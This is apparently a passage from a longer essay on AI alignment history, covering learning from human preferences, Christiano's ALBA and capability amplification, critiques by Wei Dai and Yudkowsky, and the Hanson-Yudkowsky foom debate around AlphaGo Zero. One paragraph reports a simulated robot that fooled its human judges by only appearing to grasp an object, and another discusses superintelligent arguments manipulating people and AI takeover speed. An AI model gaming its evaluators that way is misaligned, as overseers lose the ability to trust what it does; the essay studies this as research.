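If nobody can write down a reward for what people want, a program might be able to learn one. Christiano, DeepMind's Shane Legg and Jan Leike, and three colleagues tried this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (June 2017). Their agent begins by acting more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score the agent's behaviour in line with these choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximise its score, and people compare new clips as the agent improves.

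If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over the two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with clips in place of players. If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 2, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person picks the first clip. If the person picks the second instead, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂.

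The researchers tested the method on the seven Atari games from the first DQN paper and hid the score from the agent. For each game, people made 5,500 comparisons, which took about five hours. On most games, this worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of comparisons made by a program that looked up the true score. With the program's comparisons, the agent matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Beam Rider and Pong, but never did on Breakout or Space Invaders. On Enduro, a driving game, the agent with human judges beat one that could see the score. An agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, and the judges rewarded it for getting closer. On Q*bert, the agent with human judges failed to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

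The results on Atari were therefore mixed, and the method isn't needed for games that already have a score. A better demonstration was a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward. It learned from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard stage in training language models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

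Training on human judgments has a limit, which the researchers ran into at once. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, and the judges rewarded it even though it only appeared to be grasping the object. A system much more capable than its judges could mislead them in ways that are harder to notice, and ALBA was meant to deal with that problem.

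### How a weak system could train a stronger one

As Stuart Armstrong of FHI describes it in *ALBA*, the ALBA scheme starts with a human training a reward for an agent, A1. Many runs of A1 working together then form a more capable overseer, which trains a reward for a stronger agent, A2, and so on. In slides from January, Christiano (2017) described the aim as producing aligned versions of "whatever AI systems actually work". He expected that if the aligned version was noticeably worse than the unaligned one, developers would skimp on safety and unaligned AI would gain influence.

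Christiano called the step from one run to many "capability amplification". In an invented example, A1 answers a question about as well as a careful person could in one minute. A town asks whether it should build a bridge. One run of A1 splits the question into parts, others estimate the traffic, the cost and the state of the riverbed, and a last run combines their answers. If ten runs produce an answer worth ten minutes of thought, and A2 is trained to produce the same answer in one run, then ten runs of A2 are worth 100 minutes. After six rounds, a single run would be worth a million minutes, or nearly two years. The calculation assumes that every question divides neatly, that each new system copies the old group perfectly, and that the group is still trying to do what the town wants.

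In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without using any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, published on 19 October, Christiano called it "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy".

AlphaGo Zero learns two functions, p and v, which serve the same purposes as AlphaGo's policy and value networks. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search guided by p and v. The search usually finds a better move than p alone would. Training then adjusts p to predict the move the search chose, and v to predict the winner of games AlphaGo Zero plays against itself.

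Suppose p gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search tries them 400, 1,000 and 200 times, favouring the second because it keeps leading to good positions. Training then moves p towards the shares of tries each move received, which are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. The next search from a similar position starts by favouring the second move, so it can use its 1,600 steps to look further ahead. It again finds something better, and p is trained towards the new result. The original AlphaGo did not train any network on the results of its search.

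| | AlphaGo Zero | Capability amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast system | p and v | A question-answering system, for example |
| Slower, stronger version | Tree search that consults p and v many times | Many runs that split a question and combine the answers |
| Training | p learns to predict the search's decision | The system learns to predict the group's answer |
| Next round | A better p makes the search stronger | A better system makes the group stronger |
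| Outside check | The rules of Go determine a winner | None comparable |

Christiano thought the resemblance mattered because the process doesn't require anyone to write a reward function for human values. It repeatedly applies a method for improving a system. If that method preserves alignment and the first system is close enough to aligned, the final one might be both powerful and safe. He acknowledged that tree search would not preserve alignment if someone used it to pursue a simple goal in the real world, but he hoped that letting a well-meaning system "think longer" would preserve it.

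The comparison fails in the table's last row. When LessWrong republished the essay in January 2019, a commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that someone eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps p grounded in reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than his scheme in this way, and more likely to be stable. A simulated game has a winner even when both players move at random. But if every run of A1 is wrong about what the townspeople want from their bridge, the group's answer contains the same error and A2 learns it, with no equivalent of a lost game to reveal the error.

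Training on games with a clear winner doesn't fully protect a system from flaws. KataGo, which trains in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, still had a serious blind spot after millions of games with definite results.

### The exchange with Wei Dai

In March 2016, before AlphaGo Zero existed, Christiano had defended ALBA against Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money. They argued in the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, after cousin_it asked whether MIRI should rethink its research. Dai said Christiano's proposal was the only somewhat developed alternative he knew of, and that he was sceptical of it.

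Dai doubted that an AI could learn to leave philosophical questions, including what is valuable, to the people it served. The first agent in ALBA would be less capable than a human, yet it would have to resist persuasive but wrong arguments and train its successor to resist them too. He asked what percentage of humans could do this and suspected the answer was zero.

Christiano replied that the AI had to want to defer to people and have a rough idea of how they would like to handle their uncertainty in the meantime, but did not have to be good at philosophy. An employee who thinks 100 times faster than you and is hopeless at philosophy can still recognise that a question is yours to decide. Dai objected that people who are bad at philosophy usually fail to notice that a question is philosophical. A programmer could teach an AI to recognise the problems philosophers already discuss, but that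 would not help with problems nobody had yet thought of.

To show how deferring could go wrong, Dai described a future in which a trading partner sends your AI an offer to merge the two systems. The offer includes a design for the merged system and arguments that the design is safer and fair to both owners. Every second you spend deciding weakens your bargaining position. Your AI can't find a flaw but isn't sure the new design would preserve your values, so it asks you. It also warns you not to read the arguments yourself, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might manipulate you.

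Christiano liked the example and said he had not previously thought of bargaining as a competitive advantage. He conceded that his kind of oversight is difficult when decisions must be fast, and suggested having people answer many such questions during training, though he wasn't sure this would work. He still thought that stopping AI from permanently distorting society's values as it took over more decisions was a separate problem from improving humanity's philosophical understanding. ALBA addressed the first problem, and he saw no reason to reject it for leaving the second unsolved.

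That reply works if people can stay in control while they remain confused. Dai's example suggests that confusion might lead them to give up control, and Christiano accepted that this could happen in bargaining. Neither persuaded the other. Dai also had doubts about MIRI's work, which he described as a bet that an unconventional approach to AI would turn out easier than the mainstream one. He thought this was "looking increasingly unlikely but still not impossible".

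### Objections from MIRI's side

Yudkowsky wrote the most detailed criticism in March 2018, and MIRI published it with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky questioned whether a group of aligned parts is itself aligned. He imagined copies of an agent that exist for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. Enough of them, each following a small part of a procedure, might design an advanced training method for neural networks. But none would understand the method or be able to tell whether the group was using it for good or evil, so their good intentions would have no effect on the result.

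Christiano answered that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He planned to build weak agents that did none of the dangerous kinds, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He thought his underlying disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far people can break intellectual work into pieces, and he proposed settling it by experiment on simple tasks.

Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with AlphaGo. The program stayed directed at winning, he wrote, because a "crisp formal loss function" at the end of the search defined winning. He imagined a network that plays slightly better Go if it runs for longer, and a second network that learns to reproduce the first one's state after 100 steps. Repeating this can't produce unlimited improvement if the original network stops getting better at some point, since no outside signal identifies the winning moves. Christiano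 agreed that amplification can do no better than a person thinking for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected such a person to reach good enough answers.

Yudkowsky was most interested in the possibility that the scheme could imitate people exactly, because an exact imitation of a good person would be just as good. But he thought this was harder than surpassing them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that would beat Shusaku, a 19th-century Japanese master, than one whose moves a scholar could not tell from his. He also thought that an AI able to imitate people perfectly would already be dangerously powerful, and that a less exact imitation of a good person might not be good. Christiano said he did not rely on perfect imitation. He needed overseers who could understand what the weaker system was doing, and techniques to make it behave acceptably in the worst case. If Yudkowsky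 could show that either was impossible, Christiano wrote, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed".

Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's machine-learning programme, wrote *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* in 2017, after leaving MIRI. She pointed out that ALBA could produce safe versions only of systems that get their abilities from learning, not of those that depend on search or logic. She also found the proposal hard to work on, because each part was plausible but she saw no way to prove or disprove it. Christiano replied that researchers should begin with learning because it was the dominant component of powerful AI and posed the harder safety problems.

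Armstrong thought ALBA was good in practice but objected to its central idea. A reward may match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances, but a more capable agent can create circumstances that nobody considered during training. He therefore did not think "aligned" had a clear meaning apart from a level of capacity, and so doubted that an agent could stay aligned as its capacity grew.

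Writers also disagreed about how much performance a safe system would give up. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach fail, because developers would choose the faster system. In 2017 he had put the chance that amplification could eventually train safe versions of the best agents of one common type at perhaps as high as 50%. Ofer, a LessWrong user, was much less hopeful in the 2019 discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, giving a 5% chance that OpenAI could build an aligned AGI this way in at most twice the time an unaligned one would take, and a 30% chance that it could do so in at most ten times as long.

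Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not work unless someone already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended "throwing as much money at Paul as he says he can use", because he thought it was rare for an idea to squarely address even one difficulty. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties but thought agent foundations would run into them too. He thought MIRI's theory could avoid them only if people gave up large-scale machine learning altogether, which he called "a very serious handicap". By then, MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent in its private research.

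## AlphaGo Zero, the dispute with Hanson, and later verdicts

Christiano took AlphaGo Zero as a model for aligning AI. Yudkowsky used it in an argument he had been having with Hanson since 2008 about whether a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world within weeks.

### The foom debate

Yudkowsky thought a single project could get far ahead of everyone else. He expected a few deep insights, perhaps ten, to carry AI from below human ability to far above it, and he thought a project that found them could build a system that improved itself. Hanson expected capable AI to consist of many specialised parts. Many firms would build, copy and trade those parts, so the whole economy would speed up together and nobody would get far ahead.

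*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) opens with a post in which Hanson imagines a company called UberTool. It plans to use each of its tools to improve the others, keep the improvements to itself, and then suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor to believe this. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never took over anything. Hanson argued that Engelbart fell short because most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had once taken over the world. He thought they succeeded where Engelbart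 failed mainly because their improvements fed back more strongly into further improvement.

Much of the later argument depended on what Hanson meant by "architecture". In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary he wrote in 2011, he used the word for the organisation of thinking in general, as opposed to "content", which is everything a mind knows about particular topics. Machine learning researchers normally use it for the layout of a network. An architectural insight in Hanson's sense would require restructuring a mind and would help it think about almost anything. Foom required such insights to be powerful enough for a system that started out knowing almost nothing to know more than the rest of the world a few weeks later. Hanson thought powerful architectural insights were rare. He wrote that most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

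Hanson wrote the summary after debating Yudkowsky in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Before the debate the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40, and afterwards it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32. Hanson thought this probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such debates.

### The first exchange, in 2016

In his essay on the match with Lee, Yudkowsky wrote that everything about AlphaGo had matched his picture of how AI would advance. One company had a big insight and jumped ahead, even though it had published the method behind the version that beat Fan Hui. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the firms that sold Go programs, and it had used few of the small refinements in the best open-source ones. On Atari, one learning method had handled games that might otherwise have taken dozens of companies, each with experts on a different game. Yudkowsky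 said this was the kind of event that Hanson had called "architecture" and doubted. He also recalled telling Hanson in 2008 that AI companies did not trade modules. Hanson had answered that they would once AI got better, but AI had since improved and DeepMind still had not traded any.

The point about trade is fair, but DeepMind used a lot of other people's work without buying it. Earlier Go programmers had developed Monte Carlo tree search, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and AlphaGo first learned from games that people had played. His use of "architecture" is harder to defend. DQN was a useful general tool, but it needed a new network for each Atari game and was far from an insight into how to think about any subject.

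In *How Different AGI Software?*, a reply on his blog, Hanson accepted that a small team working in secret can sometimes greatly improve one of its firm's products with a single innovation. He argued that nations are different, because each combines the work of so many firms that no one innovation makes much difference, and a nation that stopped sharing ideas with others would mostly hurt itself. He compared an AGI to a nation, because it would have to be competent at nearly every mental task that matters to an economy, and a Go program to a product, because it does only one thing. On this view, AlphaGo could be a big jump by a small team and still be unremarkable as software.

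He also said he would change his mind if someone assembled a dataset of software projects and innovations and showed that some kinds of AI gained more than other software from a few very general advances. People could then estimate the chance of foom, which he did not put at zero. A commenter on the post gave a small example from Arimaa, a board game in which a computer had also recently beaten the human champion. The winning program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year, enough for an expected score of 91% against its earlier version. Two changes had contributed about 80 points each, a few had added 25 to 35, and the rest came from many small ones. The two largest account for 40% of the gain, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's. But this is one program for one game, and neither man cited a larger dataset in their exchange the following year.

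The weakness in Hanson's argument is its assumption that people would have to build an AGI's many abilities one by one. This came up when Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy interviewed him. According to the notes, *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he thought the human brain contained many different modules, and that the more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving one. If a job passes through ten modules that take an hour each, making one of them ten times faster cuts the total from 10 hours to 9.1. With only two modules taking five hours each, the same improvement would cut it to 5.5.

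Open Philanthropy thought a few insights might instead produce an AI that could learn very quickly how to improve in many areas. The finished system might be extremely complicated, but its learning algorithms would have created the complexity, not its designers. Hanson's argument about modules does not really answer this. AlphaGo's networks learned a great many weights that nobody at DeepMind had to set by hand. It was still unclear whether the same approach could work for the whole range of human tasks.

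In March, the month of the match, an economist writing for Econlib (2016) judged that Hanson had won the debate. The economist saw no reason to find Yudkowsky's scenarios plausible and would be grateful just to have self-driving cars within ten years.

### What AlphaGo Zero did

Yudkowsky had mentioned in his March 2016 essay that Demis Hassabis hoped to train a Go program from scratch. On 18 October 2017, DeepMind announced that it had done so. Silver and Hassabis explain in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that the new program began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Its only input was the black and white stones, while earlier versions had also used a few features designed by engineers. One network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the program no longer played games out quickly to the end to see who would win.

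After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. After 40 days it was also stronger than Master, the version that had beaten Ke Jie. The ratings in the table are approximate because they come from DeepMind's chart. TPUs (tensor processing units) are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Version | Elo rating | Main chips used in play |
|---|---|---|
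| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | about 3,100 | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | about 3,700 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat Ke Jie | about 4,800 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | over 5,000 | 4 TPUs |

By the Elo formula, a program rated 1,300 points above AlphaGo Lee would lose to it about one game in 1,800. The small number of chips is also impressive, but it is the number used for playing, not training. AlphaGo Zero trained on millions of games. Even one million games in three days is nearly four a second, and each move required a search of 1,600 steps, so training must have needed far more hardware than a match.

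### Yudkowsky's case and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate. He first pointed out that Go players had spent centuries working out standard sequences and tactics and teaching them to children, and that AlphaGo Zero played better without using any of this knowledge. He understood Hanson to believe that the need for such accumulated knowledge would keep an AI from quickly becoming good at many things. Yudkowsky recalled saying in the debate that people's accumulated skills were "crap", and thought events had proved him right.

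For Go, they largely had. The obvious objection is that the rules of Go contain everything a program needs to rediscover what people know about the game, whereas no amount of self-play will reveal which drugs cure a disease. Yudkowsky anticipated this and replied that people had the rules too, yet needed centuries to learn Go. He said that if Hanson's side now wanted to claim that the real world contains facts that even a very fast AI could not learn quickly, they should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. This was a useful challenge, but the assumption was hardly new, since Hanson had always said that most innovation comes from detailed practice.

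Yudkowsky then argued that a single laboratory was not supposed to get so far ahead. If nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, he wrote, the reason must be Google's chips, or DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas such as ResNets, a published design that makes very deep networks easier to train. But others could still catch up under either explanation, and in Go they did, with KataGo in 2019. Two years is still a long lead if, as Yudkowsky feared, an AI needs only weeks to take over, but DeepMind's program had no way to turn its lead at Go into a lead at anything else.

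He also noted that Go programs had taken only about two years to go from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was no longer really bothering with the game. None of this required an AI to improve its own design, the main subject of his 2008 argument, so he concluded that something that looks like foom can happen without self-improvement. Hanson could accept nearly all of this, since he had never denied that progress on a narrow task can be fast.

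Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that it lacked whatever makes people so much more general. Hanson expected AI to advance slowly, one domain at a time, with parts from a large market, even after someone had found that missing ingredient. Yudkowsky argued that if Hanson were right, progress without the ingredient should not look as fast and simple as it did. Hanson rejected this inference from Go to AGI.

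Hanson replied on LessWrong that the question was how fast one system could gain on the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Averaged over all those tasks, he said, progress had been slow, and he had estimated that reaching human level at past rates might take centuries. Computer science already had simple, general tools that far outperform people, such as linear regression and methods for sorting lists, and nobody thought these were close to AGI. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and expected people to find others. He accepted that architecture can matter a lot within a simple tool, but said that most useful software combines many tools and that the main difficulty is managing the combination. He thought the best evidence about broad systems was the complexity of existing ones, such as the human brain.

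One reader called the reply defensive, because Hanson had looked for reasons AlphaGo Zero might not be evidence and had given it almost no weight. Hanson answered that he was treating it as the difference between knowing N simple general tools and knowing N + 1. The reader's argument was better than that answer suggests. DeepMind had simplified the program by removing the human games, the hand-designed features and the second network, and the program had become stronger, which matters if managing complexity is the main obstacle.

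Hanson was still right that success at one board game is weak evidence about systems as broad as an economy. Suppose AlphaGo Zero's success was 1.5 times as likely if Yudkowsky was right about foom as if Hanson was. Someone who had given Yudkowsky's view a 20% chance should raise it to 27%. Hanson could remain confident after a change that small, and Yudkowsky could still feel that the evidence was going his way.

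Another reader, who found Hanson more convincing but was unsure, said that two things would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view. One was a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and much the same throughout, and the other was a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. AlphaGo Zero would be only one entry in that record. These criteria were more useful than most of the exchange because people could check later whether they had been met.

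Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson gave a new date or probability for AGI in these texts. In October 2017, Yudkowsky conceded only that AlphaGo had improved faster than he had bet it would. He attributed this to reality being "more extreme" than he was, and further from Hanson's position. Hanson conceded nothing about AGI. In September 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would later know more about the problem and could use the resources better.

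### Yudkowsky's account of his mistake

Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation in September 2021, more than a year after the language model GPT-3 had shown that one network could handle a wide range of text tasks. In a written conversation, he and the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed whether Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI uses its abilities to improve them. Ngo thought he had. Ngo also asked whether Christiano's arguments for steady progress before any such takeoff had changed Yudkowsky's mind. Yudkowsky did not remember that they had, but said he had "shifted a lot" because of AlphaZero and "the entire deep learning revolution".

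Yudkowsky had not moved closer to Hanson's view. He said he had focused on self-improvement in 2008 because it was his strongest argument against Hanson's objections. He had missed the possibility that those objections would fail sooner and for a more boring reason. Developers could get powerful systems by "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something and actually getting progress". Yudkowsky thought he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. He also blamed the audience that had nodded along with Hanson for leading him to consider how Hanson might be right, rather than how his own view might be wrong in the opposite direction.

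A few days later, in a comment to the MIRI donor Jaan Tallinn, he wrote that deep learning in the 2010s had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. By 2021 he was making the kind of admission about deep learning as a whole that he had made only about Go in 2017.

Yudkowsky kept his argument about self-improvement. He said he had always meant it to explain how a sufficiently capable AGI could go far beyond people, not how AI would reach human level. He still expected a sufficiently smart AGI to improve itself very rapidly if people lost control of it. AlphaGo and the language models provided no test of that claim, because they had not reached that level of capability.

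Ngo replied that Yudkowsky should have drawn a more general lesson. If someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, he should have become less sure that self-improvement was the key to understanding the danger. Since another surprise might come before AGI, Ngo said, Yudkowsky should also be less sure of his current argument that very capable AI would be extremely dangerous because it would plan effectively towards its goals. Yudkowsky agreed that there might be another revolution, but said that expecting it to bring a particular benefit was like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball had come up 37.

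Yudkowsky and Ngo were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky was right that the possibility of a surprise is no reason for optimism, because a surprise could make AI harder to align as easily as it could make it safer. Ngo's point was about confidence, and someone who missed the most important development of the previous decade does have some reason to be less confident in their next forecast, whether it is optimistic or pessimistic.

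### Did deep learning refute both of them?

Yudkowsky's description of his mistake was rather flattering, since it implied that he had been wrong only in not going far enough. In a later LessWrong thread, one user recalled updating "pretty heavily" towards Yudkowsky at the time of AlphaGo. Another objected to Yudkowsky's habit of picturing a line from Hanson's views to his own and placing deep learning beyond his end of it. This user thought deep learning's success lay mostly off the line, "contradicting both Eliezer and Robin's prior models in different ways".

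Hanson and Yudkowsky both seem to have been partly wrong. Hanson had expected different abilities to need a lot of separate engineering, but simple networks learned many of them from data. Yudkowsky had expected clever algorithms to matter far more than hardware, but developers used enormous amounts of hardware. Evidence that one of them was wrong is therefore not enough to show that the other was right.

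The same user thought events had also weakened Yudkowsky's claim that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between early AI and the village idiot. Someone answered that in several games AI had gone from worse than people to better within years or even months. The user replied that the time AI takes to cross the human range should be compared with the time it takes to reach it. By AI Impacts' dates, Go programs took about 30 years to cross the whole range, though the last part went very quickly. Such a slow crossing is hard to reconcile with a tiny gap, at least in Go.

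Another LessWrong critic went back to Yudkowsky's early essays and thought he had confidently dismissed artificial neural networks, calling this "a substantial misprediction for an intelligence researcher in 2008". The criticism is fair about his tone, but that same year he had allowed that people might build AI out of algorithms they did not understand. He was right to consider that possibility but gave it too little weight.

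### The 2023 comparison

In 2023, a LessWrong user made the most systematic attempt to score the debate, in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. The user picked out predictions from the 2008 to 2013 posts and transcripts on which strong evidence had since appeared. For each prediction, the user judged whether someone who believed Yudkowsky or someone who believed Hanson would have been more surprised by what happened.

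| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts about the world, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer emulations of human brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, but only weak evidence |
| Can different AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as their designs converge | Hanson |
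| Will improvements to one AI project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Not much, with the right architecture | Yes, a great deal | Unclear, perhaps leaning to Hanson |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Hanson, on the most direct reading |

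The user concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, but that someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw. Computing power was arguably Yudkowsky's most important miss. In the debate he guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. According to the post, the computing power used to train AI systems doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, growing about 65,000-fold over 16 doublings. A 1996 desktop might still be enough for someone who knew the best possible algorithm, so nobody has strictly refuted the guess, but it would not have led anyone to expect what happened.

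AlphaGo Zero affects only the question about human knowledge, where the user counted it as some evidence for Yudkowsky. The user counted language models such as GPT-4 as evidence for Hanson, because their developers had trained them on a significant fraction of everything people have written. The paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, lists 18 people who worked on the data, more than it lists for the architecture. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, which is less orderly than Go and hides part of the game from each player, also needed human games to get started. The user was unsure which evidence should count for more, because that depends on whether AGI will resemble a language model or AlphaGo Zero.

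Several people disputed the scores. One was surprised that Hanson won on sharing. Developers can sometimes average the weights of two image generators and get a sensible result, but this commenter knew of no way for two language models to exchange what they have learned, except by training one on the other's output. Another thought Yudkowsky should have won this question because developers mostly train new systems from scratch. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought the post was too kind to Hanson in general, since Hanson's admiration for Cyc suggested that deep learning could not possibly work.

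The fairest short verdict in the thread gave Yudkowsky a clear win on short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson one on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. Yudkowsky's win on timelines was only relative. He had not named a date for AI's arrival, and had said during the debate, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". He looked better than Hanson because events had made a wait of centuries seem far too long.

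The comparison also raised a doubt about Yudkowsky's memory of the debate. In 2021 he said he had argued in it that people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", which hinted that one general design could handle many tasks. The user searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find that argument. Yudkowsky may have made it somewhere else or been thinking of a similar passage. In *Foom Debate, Again*, which MIRI included in the 2013 book, Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had not described Hanson's position well.

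Yudkowsky did write in the debate that an AI able to do jobs such as biology research would probably be able to learn many other jobs too. He was predicting breadth, and the user pointed out that he had not predicted a simple design. The undecided reader's 2017 test was about simplicity of design, and language models did fairly well on it. GPT-3 is mostly one very large network, arguably simpler than AlphaGo's combination of networks and tree search, and it can do far more. Hanson's supporters could answer that many small improvements separated GPT-4 from GPT-3, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had said. A commenter thought the main difference was much more computing power, together with a lot of engineering. If so, the system's design stayed simple while building it became an enormous project, a combination that neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had clearly predicted in 2008.
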